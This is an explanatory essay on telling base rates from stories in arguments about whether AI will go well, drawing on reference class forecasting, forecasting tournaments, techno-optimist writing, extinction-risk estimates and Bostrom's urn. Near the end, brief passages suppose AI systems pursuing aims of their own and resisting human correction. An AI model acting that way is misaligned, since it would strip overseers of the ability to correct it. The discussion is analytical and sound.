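# Stories and base rates in arguments about whether AI will go well

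## Base rates, stories and how to tell one from the other

People who try to predict how artificial intelligence will affect humanity have no earlier case to study, because no past society left a record of building machines more capable than its own members. Many forecasters and commentators therefore look at what happened after people invented other powerful technologies, how earlier predictions of disaster turned out, or what became of animals that had to share the planet with a cleverer species. Some of these arguments count how a set of past cases ended. Others are narrative heuristics, rules of thumb by which a person fits the present to a familiar story and predicts its ending without counting anything. The two can sound alike in conversation. Psychologists and planners have worked since the 1970s on how to tell them apart, mostly on subjects far from AI, such as school textbooks and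 railway budgets.

In a typical argument about AI, an optimist says that people have feared every big new technology, that the fears passed and most people ended up better off, and that AI will go the same way. A pessimist answers that the last time a much more intelligent species appeared on Earth, it was humans, and that the other great apes now survive only where humans let them. Both may be right about the history, but they disagree about what kind of thing AI is. The optimist classes it as a new technology, while the pessimist treats its arrival as an encounter between a more and a less intelligent species. Their conclusions follow almost directly from these classifications, which neither has justified.

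In forecasting, a base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. If 30 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a town closed within a year, the base rate of closure within a year is 30% and the reference class is those 100 restaurants. Neither the optimist nor the pessimist has given a number or listed cases, but the optimist implies a base rate of good outcomes close to 100% among technologies, and the pessimist implies a similar rate of bad outcomes among outwitted species.

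### A textbook that took eight years

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, contains the standard illustration of what a base rate can do. In 1976 Kahneman, a psychologist, was on a team writing a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. About a year into the work, he asked everyone to write down how many months the team still needed to produce a complete draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert in curriculum development to recall other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing, and to say how long they had taken from the same stage.

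According to Kahneman and Lovallo, the expert was silent for a long time, then said that about 40% of those teams had eventually given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or needed more than ten. He could think of no advantage his own team had over the others, and his impression was that it was slightly below average in resources and potential. Nobody in the room disputed the figures or proposed scrapping the project. The team went on as before and finished about eight years later. Kahneman adds in *Beware the 'inside view'*, a later account, that the ministry had lost its enthusiasm by then and no school ever used the textbook.

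Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the team's way of predicting the inside view, meaning a prediction from the details of the case at hand. The members knew how many chapters they planned and how long the first two had taken, and they extrapolated, perhaps adding a few months for safety. The outside view is a prediction from the statistics of similar cases. It works better on a problem like this one because a planner who lists foreseeable delays will leave out most of the real ones. Over the following years, divorces, illnesses and quarrels with officials held up the work. Each was too unlikely to plan for, but so many things can go wrong in a long project that some of them almost certainly will. The other teams' completion times already include delays of this kind, so nobody has to predict them individually.

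The expert already knew how the other teams had fared, yet the estimate he wrote down was in the same optimistic range as everyone else's. He had not connected what he knew about those teams with his forecast for his own until Kahneman asked.

A base rate is only where a forecast starts. Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height when you know only that she lives in New York City. The best guess is the average height of women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, you guess higher. Statisticians call the starting point a prior, the probability a person holds before seeing evidence specific to the case. A base rate is one source of priors, and gut feeling is another. For the curriculum team, the starting point was a 40% chance of never finishing, and the expert's remark about the team's resources was a reason to go somewhat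 higher. In the 1993 version of the story, the forecast is an even chance of failure.

This anecdote is weak evidence for the outside view. Kahneman calls the match between the forecast and the eight years "surely a fluke" and says that it should not count as evidence for the method. The reference class was also limited to the teams one man could recall on the spot, several of them in some detail. If he recalled five, "about 40%" means two teams. The story shows how much the inside and outside views of the same project can differ, but testing whether the outside view is more accurate required many more cases.

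### Pricing a motorway

Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large building projects, did so for transport, and he turned Kahneman's question to the expert into a procedure known as reference class forecasting: predicting a case from the recorded distribution of outcomes in its reference class, then adjusting for known differences. The British Department for Transport hired him to write guidance on it. The method that Flyvbjerg (2004) sets out in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* has three steps:

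1. Identify a reference class of past projects, broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable with the new one.
2. Establish how outcomes were distributed in that class, from credible data on enough projects, normally at least ten.
3. Place the new project at an appropriate point in the distribution.

He warns that the last step involves some intuition, so that optimism can creep back in there.

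A planned motorway that its engineers expect to cost £100 million belongs to the class of road projects. Flyvbjerg compared the final costs of past projects with their budgets at approval, in constant prices, and worked out how much a planner must add to a new budget to keep the risk of an overrun below a chosen level. For roads, adding 15% leaves an even chance of an overrun, and adding 32% cuts that to one in five. A government that accepts an even chance should therefore set aside £115 million, and one that wants to be 80% sure of staying within budget should set aside £132 million. The planner doesn't need to know why roads run over budget or guess whether this one will hit bad soil or a lawsuit.

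Sixteen years later, the consultancy Oxford Global Projects repeated the exercise with far more data in the Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). The table compares the two results. "Fixed links" are bridges and tunnels.

| Class | Projects, 2004 | Addition for 50% certainty | Addition for 80% certainty | Projects, 2020 | Addition for 50% certainty | Addition for 80% certainty |
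|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Fixed links | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% |

The typical rail overrun fell by half when the class grew to nearly eight times as many railways. The typical road overrun, which came from a larger class to begin with, hardly changed, but the road figure for cautious planners rose by 15 percentage points. The base rates shifted this much even under nearly ideal conditions, with hundreds of similar projects, an outcome measured in pounds, and public accounts to check it against. The consultants considered a class of fewer than 20 projects too small for proper forecasting, and the data included only 18 British railways, so they advised using the international class for British rail.

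The Department for Transport now also distinguishes between stages of planning. In its May 2024 guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, it told planners to add 56% to the cost of a rail scheme at the earliest stage, 33% at the next and 30% at the full business case. The figures for roads were 46%, 23% and 20%. Planners may need to add more than the standard figure if a project is particularly novel, so novelty calls for more caution and doesn't excuse them from looking at the record of past schemes.

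Planners who follow the method mostly seem to predict better. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 papers and describes the evidence as generally positive but mixed. For 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method gave more accurate cost forecasts than the conventional one. In Iceland, a researcher saw no clear reason for the road authority to adopt it, because the authority's forecasts were already good. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some bad dams and also some worthwhile ones, with no gain overall. Critics argue that overruns owe more to complexity and honest error than to optimism, in which case a standard addition to the estimate doesn't address their main causes.

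Two findings in the review matter for applying the method to AI. One study found that reference class forecasting beat its rivals only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Another, of 52 projects, encountered the trade-off that Flyvbjerg's first step tries to balance, which is that matching more features makes the class more accurate in principle but leaves fewer projects in it to count. Flyvbjerg has argued that the outside view helps most with projects of a kind that a given organisation or place has never attempted. This requires that similar projects have been done elsewhere, as when a city building its first metro looks at other cities' metros, and AI may not have such precedents.

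### What an hour of training did

Political events are more like AI than motorways are, because each one looks unique. The best evidence about forecasting them comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams put probabilities on hundreds of questions, such as whether anyone would be killed in a violent incident in the South China Sea in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Each year it picked out the most accurate 2% and called them superforecasters, a word that now means anyone with a documented record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept that rank from one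 year to the next, far more than would have done so by luck.

The organisers graded forecasts by the Brier score. They squared the gap between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome, then added the squares. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it happens (0.2² + 0.2²) and 1.28 if it does not (0.8² + 0.8²). A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

The project's researchers randomly assigned volunteers either to a course in probabilistic reasoning that took less than an hour or to no course. The course covered reference classes (under the name "comparison classes"), averaging independent estimates, using statistical models and common biases. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the control group, and that the advantage appeared in all four years. Mellers and colleagues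 (2014), who looked at the first two years, found gains in both calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated when, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to give high probabilities to what will happen and low ones to what will not.

It is harder to say how much of this came from reference classes in particular. In the final year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used, and comparison classes were the only principle associated with significantly better scores. But that is a correlation in people's own reports, and good forecasters may just be more likely to use comparison classes. In the first year, some volunteers had taken a different course, in building scenarios, which covered questioning assumptions, finding the main causes at work, and thinking through best and worst cases.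 They beat the control group by 11%, while those who had learned about probability and base rates beat it by 10%. So the experiment is good evidence that disciplined thinking improves forecasts and that an hour is enough to teach some of it, but it does not establish that counting cases works better than thinking carefully about causes.

Tetlock ran an earlier and smaller tournament with political experts between 1987 and 2003, and its results bear more directly on arguments from history. Simple rules that extended existing trends did better than the experts. The worst forecasters among the experts were those Tetlock called hedgehogs, who "know one big thing" and stretch it to cover new subjects. The belief that technology always works out is an example, as is the belief that the smarter party always wins. The better forecasters, whom he called foxes, drew on many small pieces of knowledge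 and distrusted grand schemes. Tetlock advises starting from the outside view and then adjusting with the inside view, and he considers hedgehogs useful as a source of ideas for foxes to weigh.

This evidence all concerns the near future. The questions in the IARPA tournament were about events more than a month and less than a year ahead. Kokotajlo wrote that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to about two years out, and much less so at five, ten or twenty. He concluded that the research doesn't directly show how predictable advanced AI is, or whether reference classes help there, though he thought the habits of good forecasters looked general enough to be worth copying. Since then, forecasts about AI have built up their own track record.

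### Other things people call the outside view

Kokotajlo ended his summary of this research by calling for far more use of the outside view than comes naturally. Two years later he wanted people who discuss AI to stop using the phrase, because of how they were using it. *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), published on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, opens with someone telling him that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, so any attempt to understand one has to rely on the outside view. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and a takeoff is its rise from there to something far more capable.) Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would be an excellent way to predict the next takeoff if there had already been many.

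He listed, from memory of hundreds of conversations, what people had meant by the term. Some meant reference class forecasting, and a few had a dataset. Many meant an analogy with one or a few past cases, which were too few or too loosely matched to supply a base rate. Others thought a claim sounded wild or like science fiction, and concluded that the outside view must count against it. Others were deferring to a source such as surveyed experts, the financial markets or educated opinion. And some were reporting an intuition, for instance that an event seemed unlikely "on priors", when they hadn't drawn the prior from any class of cases.

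A subtler item on the list is correcting for bias by feel. Somebody notices that his friends expect powerful AI soon, suspects that his circle attracts people who think so, and adds a few years to his own forecast. This feels like taking the outside view, but he has guessed how many years to add and has not asked which biases might push the other way. In the original research, data from the reference class determined the size of the correction.

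Kokotajlo says each of these methods is the right tool in some situations, even the dislike of weird claims. He objects when people claim support for one method from evidence for another. The budgets and the tournaments support prediction from counted cases, so they don't support a person who says "on the outside view, this is unlikely" and means "this sounds odd". He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, and nobody appears to have checked that figure.

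Some readers thought Kokotajlo had gone too far. In a discussion under a copy of *Taboo "Outside View"*, one reviewer objected that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and that asking a speaker to be more specific would work without a ban. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own. Another reviewer kept using both "outside view" and "inside view" because he or she saw a real difference between arguments from patterns and the general shape of things and arguments from mechanisms and how particular parts work. In that usage, neither kind is inherently more scientific. The disagreement over vocabulary matters little, since all of them want speakers to say which method they are using. For arguments about AI, the narrow meaning of "outside view", prediction from the statistics of similar cases, has a practical advantage because readers can ask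 anyone who claims to use it for the statistics.

The optimist and the pessimist would both struggle to give a base rate. The optimist has a huge class of cases in mind but has not counted them. The pessimist has one case, humans and apes, or a handful if other species count, so the argument is an analogy. Analogies can be very useful, and this one may well illustrate something true about what happens when one party can out-plan another, but no one can get a percentage from it.

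### Five questions for an argument from history

The experience of planners and forecasters suggests five questions to ask when somebody predicts the future of AI from the past. They apply equally to hopeful and gloomy arguments.

1. What are the cases? Someone who says that technology has always worked out should be able to begin a list, and the first few entries will raise problems. Are weapons on it? Are inventions that governments banned, or that nobody adopted? In transport each row of the data was a particular road or bridge with a budget and a final bill. Where no such list exists, the speaker is telling a story, which may still be a good one.

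2. Who selected them, and how? Kahneman's expert named the teams he happened to remember. Historical examples tend to reach an argument the same way, because someone found them vivid or because they suited the point. There is also a kind of selection that no honest researcher can undo by working harder. If some past event had killed everyone, nobody would be around to enter it in the record, so every list that living people compile shows a perfect rate of survival, whatever the danger was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

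3. What outcome did they count? Among the 5,303 IT projects in the Department for Transport's data, the median cost overrun was zero, while the average was 42%. It is true that a typical IT project comes in on budget, and also true that a company which planned on that basis would lose a great deal of money, because the bad projects are so bad. The optimist about AI usually counts how things turned out for most people. The pessimist usually has in mind an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers (studies differ in the exact definition). A long run of improvement in the typical outcome can go together with a real chance of the other.

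4. How many cases are there? Flyvbjerg asked for at least ten and the consultants who updated his work for twenty, and they were estimating ordinary overruns. Rare disasters take many more. Suppose that each new technology of some dangerous kind carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. Ten of them in a row will pass without one about 60% of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence that the risk is lower than that. A hundred in a row would be strong evidence, since at a 5% risk such a run would happen less than once in a hundred tries.

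5. Does AI share the features that produced the outcome? Any case belongs to many classes at once, which philosophers call the reference class problem, so someone has to argue that the shared features are the ones that matter. Railways run over budget partly because they take years to plan and because their scope changes along the way, and a new railway will have both troubles. If earlier technologies turned out well because people had time to notice the harm and repair it, then the record bears on AI to the extent that AI will leave them time. If humans displaced other apes because both wanted the same land, it matters whether AI systems will want anything that people need. Neither point can be settled by adding cases to the list. Somebody has to look at how AI works.

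## "Technology has always worked out"

The best-known recent statement of the optimist's case is Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, believes that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology created it. He lists problems and the inventions that he says solved them: the Green Revolution (the high-yield crops and fertilisers that multiplied harvests from the 1960s) for starvation, electric light for darkness, heating for cold, air conditioning for heat, the internet for isolation, and vaccines for pandemics. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and thinks that slowing it down will cause deaths that it could have prevented.

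Andreessen also argues that employers in a free market pay workers according to how much one more worker adds to output, so a machine that makes workers more productive raises their pay. He writes that technology therefore "drives wages up, not down", and that 300 years of history prove it. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create and the rest goes to society. He also points out that in 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before.

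In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen grants that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, often the same technologies that did enormous good. The fairest reading of his argument is that the gains have far outweighed the harm, and that people have repaired much of the harm with further inventions.

It is still hard to get a reference class from this. Andreessen's list starts from problems that inventors solved, so no failure could appear on it. He mentions one environmental disaster, the Aral Sea, but blames it on communism. Soviet planners emptied that sea by diverting its rivers to irrigate cotton, so a historian could just as reasonably count it as a failure of irrigation. If we credit technology with good outcomes and blame governments for bad ones, technology's record will look good whatever happens. A more defensible class would be technologies that people developed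 in free markets, since Andreessen thinks markets are responsible for much of the success. That would exclude the Soviet canals for a stated reason, but it would also exclude the atomic bomb and, awkwardly, the early internet, because governments paid for both.

### Electricity, the internet and AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful argument from history in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they include major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They contrast this with an assumption they find in both utopian and dystopian forecasts, that AI is something like a separate species.

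Narayanan and Kapoor base the classification on how technologies spread. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, people and firms adopt them, and eventually whole industries reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough at the first stage may do little to hurry the last. Electric power is the usual example. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories gained little from it until about forty years after the first power stations opened in the 1880s. Owners had to replace one central steam engine and its belts with many small motors, and rearrange their buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI, too, to transform the economy over decades. They think people will mostly stay in charge, and that its harms will resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as greater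 inequality.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their forecast the median outcome and have not tried to attach probabilities to it. Somebody could accept it as the middle of the range and still think that AI has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. The forecast covers a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but they say they do not know what comes after that. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

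In November 2026 they returned to the subject with a third researcher in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The paper sorts opinions on two scales: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the human and organisational bottlenecks that slow its effects. People who rate the power high and the bottlenecks low expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to overcome every obstacle. The paper places many heads of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics. Others rate the bottlenecks high and the power low, and want AI to fit existing professions and rules. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and think too few others do. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients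 will wait nearly as long as before unless somebody also finds a faster way to test drugs.

Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that technology always works out. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, think that adapting to it will require dramatic changes to institutions, and want far more investment in resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm that other defences fail to stop. They use history mainly to predict how fast AI will change things. History is better suited to that than to Andreessen's purpose, because historians can date an invention and trace its spread but have no agreed way to judge whether it worked out.

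Many people who work on AI doubt that the old pace of technological change will hold. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarises their view that AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years. They expect this feedback loop to quickly produce superintelligence, which would change the world much faster than electricity or the internet did, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade. Kapoor and colleagues take the loop seriously enough to test for it. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. They plan to repeat the trials regularly with newer models.

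*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and warns that AI may be very different from "normal" technology. AI could differ in ways other than speed. An AI system that pursued its own aims could spread through the economy as slowly as electricity did and still be dangerous once people depended on it.

An AI system that pursued its own aims could spread through the economy as slowly as electricity did and still be dangerous once people depended on it.

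### Gains that came late

"Technology has always worked out" can mean that technologies have made people better off on balance, or that none has destroyed humanity. Evidence for the first claim doesn't support the second.

The Industrial Revolution is the most important test of the first claim, because Andreessen's 300 years of rising wages begin around then. He is right that technology greatly raised living standards over the whole period. But the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) reports a finding by the economic historian Robert Allen that challenges the mechanism: in the early decades of industrialisation, output per worker rose while real wages stagnated. Wages began to keep up with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century, too late to benefit a weaver who was 20 in 1800 during his working life.

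Economists explain the delay by two opposing effects of automation. The displacement effect occurs when a machine takes over a task, so that employers need fewer people for it and a smaller share of national income goes to workers. New technologies also create jobs by creating tasks that people do better than machines, which economists call the reinstatement effect. Displacement ruined the hand-loom weavers of Manchester, many of whom survived into the mid-nineteenth century by working 18 hours a day for collapsing wages. Reinstatement grew stronger later in that century and through the next, as firms hired engineers, machine technicians and telephone operators. Andreessen's argument about wages therefore depends on reinstatement exceeding displacement. It eventually did, but that isn't guaranteed to happen within a lifetime, or to happen again with a machine that can also learn the new tasks.

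*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* extends the complaint to much older inventions. Iron gave farmers better ploughs, but it also gave armies better weapons, and for many people the early experience may have been mostly conquest and rule by an elite. The essay concedes that iron is an imperfect example, because the tools brought immediate benefits, and that historians still dispute how early industrialisation affected living standards. Like Andreessen, it relies on selected examples and does not count how often technologies turned out well or badly.

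There is also some evidence that the delays are getting shorter. The IMF article describes the productivity gains from information and communication technology as far faster and larger than those from early steam power, and concludes that societies have become better at exploiting new technologies. But that finding concerns output, and in Allen's data wages rose later than output. Someone who groups AI with steam and electricity should expect large gains eventually, but also take seriously the chance of several bad decades for many workers.

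### A century of leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, discovered that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. In 1923 companies began selling petrol that contained it. Within two years, workers at the plants that made the additive had died of lead poisoning, and public health experts were warning against putting a known poison into the air of every city, but sales continued. Lead from exhaust fumes damaged children's brains for generations. Governments began phasing the fuel out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

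Whether leaded petrol counts against the optimist depends on what one treats as a single technology. If the technology is the car, leaded petrol was a bad side effect of an invention that most people would not give up. But tetraethyl lead on its own was a failure, and an avoidable one, since engineers already knew that alcohol also prevented knocking. Someone who counts broad technologies will find nearly all of them beneficial, because each has enough good uses to outweigh the bad ones, while someone who counts specific products will find many more failures. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but they give different base rates for the same history. AI raises the same difficulty, since it could be counted as one technology or as thousands of products.

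The word "eventually" causes a second problem. Leaded petrol has worked out in the sense that nobody now sells it for cars. By that standard, every harm that people survive will count as a success given enough time, so only a harm that nobody survives could be a counterexample.

### What a clean record proves

No invention has yet caused that kind of harm, so the second claim is true. To see how reassuring that is, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, went through a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions. He picked out every invention for which he could construct a story about how it would risk a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. He grouped these into distinct categories so that an invention that merely made an earlier one obsolete was not counted separately. His figures imply ten categories. The outcome he counted was human extinction, which none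 of the ten caused, so the observed rate is zero out of ten.

Nobody should conclude that the risk from the next such invention is zero, any more than a driver with ten safe trips should conclude that crashes are impossible. Statisticians handle this by starting with a prior and updating it. Freitas-Groff used one called Beta(0.5, 0.5), which treats the risk per category as an unknown number between 0 and 1 and gives more weight to values near either end than to those in the middle. In effect, he began with half an extinction and half a survival already in the record. Each observed survival adds one to the second figure. After *n* survivals the average estimate of the risk from the next invention is

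0.5 / (*n* + 1) = 1 / (2*n* + 2).

With ten categories that makes 1/22, or about 4.5%.

The true risk could be far from this average. On the same assumptions, there is an even chance that it is below about 2.2%, and the average is twice as high because much larger values remain possible. Freitas-Groff also calculated how dangerous the inventions could have been while leaving the clean record believable. If each category had carried a 37% risk, the chance of surviving all ten would have been 0.63^10, or about 1%, which is very unlikely but still possible.

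The estimate depends heavily on how past inventions are counted. When he counted individual inventions instead of categories, about 91 by his formula, the estimate fell to 0.5%. For a third count, he took the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly accuse of threatening extinction and assumed that the same share of past technologies would have looked threatening in their day. That gave the equivalent of seven or eight inventions and a risk of 5.9%. These figures are all for extinction within ten years of the invention. Within fifty years, they range from 0.6% to 6.3%.

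The result depends as much on the prior as on the count. The table adds two priors that Freitas-Groff did not use. The flat prior initially treats every level of risk as equally likely. The sceptical prior starts from an average risk of 1% and takes a lot of evidence to shift.

| Threatening inventions, no extinction | Freitas-Groff's prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Flat prior, Beta(1, 1) | Sceptical prior, Beta(1, 99) | Risk per invention that leaves a 1% chance of a clean record |
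|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.3% | 11.1% | 0.9% | 48% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 37% |
| 91 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.5% |

Ten survivals barely change the estimate of someone with the sceptical prior, lowering it from 1% to 0.9%. They lower the flat-prior estimate much more, but it is still nine times as high. The three estimates come close together only with 91 cases. Bringing the last column down to 1% would take about 460 threatening inventions and no extinction. An optimist who cites the clean record as proof of safety is therefore claiming too much. So is a pessimist who presents 4.5% as a finding from history, since most of that number comes from the prior.

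Freitas-Groff himself thinks the figure is too high. It starts from an even chance of extinction, which few people would assign to an invention merely because they could imagine it going badly wrong. It also leaves out all other relevant evidence, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. He suggests treating the figure as an upper bound, and gives this reference class little weight when he combines it with others. The observation selection effect is a reason to think the figure is too low, since a fatal invention would have left nobody to count it.

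The formula also requires every threatening invention to carry the same unknown risk. On that assumption, a safe outcome with gunpowder is as informative about AI as a safe outcome with hydrogen bombs. Adding cases to the list won't show whether AI is more or less dangerous than the other inventions.

The same method gives a firmer answer when the outcome has sometimes occurred, because real successes pull the estimate away from the prior. Freitas-Groff also counted inventions that transformed the world on the scale of writing or the Industrial Revolution, again using his own definitions. He estimates an 18 to 20% chance that an invention that looks capable of this in advance will do it, compared with a little over 1% for historic inventions in general. He considers the higher estimate about right for superhuman AI, or perhaps a bit low.

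### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that do moderate harm or a mix of good and harm. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white balls, some grey ones and, so far, no black ones. Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls mainly to luck, because inventors have rarely known a ball's colour before drawing it, and people can't put a ball back.

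Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's main illustration. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. It turned out to require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take large and expensive facilities to produce, so only states have built bombs. Physicists did nothing to cause this difficulty. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a person could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. Governments could not have kept such materials from everyone, and among billions of people a few would have wanted to destroy a city.

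The chemist Paul Crutzen described a real case of similar luck when he accepted a Nobel Prize in 1995. In the late 1920s Midgley, the engineer who had put lead in petrol, helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators. Decades later, chemists found that chlorine from CFCs destroys the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, atom for atom. Crutzen said that if the industry had developed bromine compounds instead, the world would probably have faced a severe ozone hole everywhere and year-round during the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to identify the cause.

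Bostrom's hypothesis concerns a broader outcome than Freitas-Groff's. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He argues that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make such an event extremely likely, unless they change how the world is governed. Even if only 0.5% of threatening inventions provided such capabilities, the chance of at least one among the next 100 would be 39%.

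The urn has the same weakness as the slogan when used as evidence about AI. It shows that a disastrous outcome could follow a run of good ones, but it gives no reason to think that the urn contains many black balls, or that AI is one of them. Bostrom's bomb made of glass and metal is imaginary, and an optimist can just as easily imagine an urn with no black balls. The urn is useful against anyone who treats the clean record as conclusive, but to go further, a pessimist has to explain what makes AI dangerous.

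### Repairing the damage in time

Optimists have a better argument than technology's good record so far, which is that societies can make dangerous inventions safer by regulating them and inventing defences against them. In the 1970s molecular biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. Vaccines protect people from diseases that ships and aeroplanes spread. After chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, governments took only thirteen years to agree on a treaty to limit them, and the layer is now recovering. Kapoor and colleagues want to strengthen this ability to respond. They treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, as only one of many defences.

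Bostrom can accept much of this, because his hypothesis applies only to a world in which governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone forbids, and states cannot reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. The disagreement is then about whether ordinary regulation is enough. He thinks that protecting against a bomb anyone could build in a kitchen might require surveillance of nearly everyone, nearly all the time. He acknowledges that a state with such powers could itself become a catastrophe. An optimist may reasonably think this remedy is more dangerous than the unknown technologies it is meant to guard against.

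The historical record of repair has two features that may not carry over to AI. The first is that people had time to notice mistakes and correct them. The response to CFCs took thirteen years, which was quick, but CFCs had been on sale for more than forty years before anyone raised the alarm, and leaded petrol lasted for a century. If AI changes society only as fast as institutions change, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there may be enough time again. If the people whom Williams describes are right that a century of progress will fit into a decade, 130 years' worth of technological change would happen during a thirteen-year negotiation.

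The second is that lead and CFCs did nothing to stop people from removing them, although companies lobbied to keep selling them. Andreessen writes that people will always be "the masters of technology", and Narayanan and Kapoor also regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control. That was true of every past technology in the relevant sense, because none of them acted on aims of its own. A pessimist who expects AI systems to do so, and to resist correction, disputes whether it will be true of AI, and the record of past technologies can't settle that dispute.

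## "Predictions of doom have always failed"

An optimist can also argue from the record of past warnings. Preachers and scientists have predicted one catastrophe after another, the argument runs, and none has happened, so AI researchers who predict the next one deserve little attention. This differs from the claim that technology always works out, because the reference class is warnings rather than technologies. Some warnings concerned things that nobody invented, such as overpopulation or a cooling climate, and many harmful technologies went without a warning for much of their history. The two classes can also have different track records. If people had warned only about the few inventions that did harm, most technologies would have turned out well even though the warnings were right.

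### Famine and the price of tin

The clearest failures were predictions that gave a date. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, persuaded tens of thousands of Americans that Christ was about to return. His followers settled on 22 October 1844, and some left their crops in the fields. Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, named 21 May 2011 and then, when that day passed, 21 October.

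Scientists have also wrongly predicted doom. The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines killed a few million people that decade, and the world's food supply grew faster than its population.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but all five prices fell, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Economists later tested the same bet over other ten-year periods since 1900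 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. Simon was therefore somewhat lucky, although Ehrlich had chosen both the metals and the decade.

Fears about new media have recurred just as regularly, with lower stakes. Socrates thought that writing would weaken people's memories, and later generations worried about novels, radio, comic books and video games. The Maclean's article *People have been worrying about the effects of new technology* mentions recent fears that Wi-Fi causes cancer and that social media is rewiring children's brains. A few of these fears had some basis. Parents in the 1960s told children not to sit too close to the television, and according to Bunk, a history website, colour sets of the time did give off radiation.

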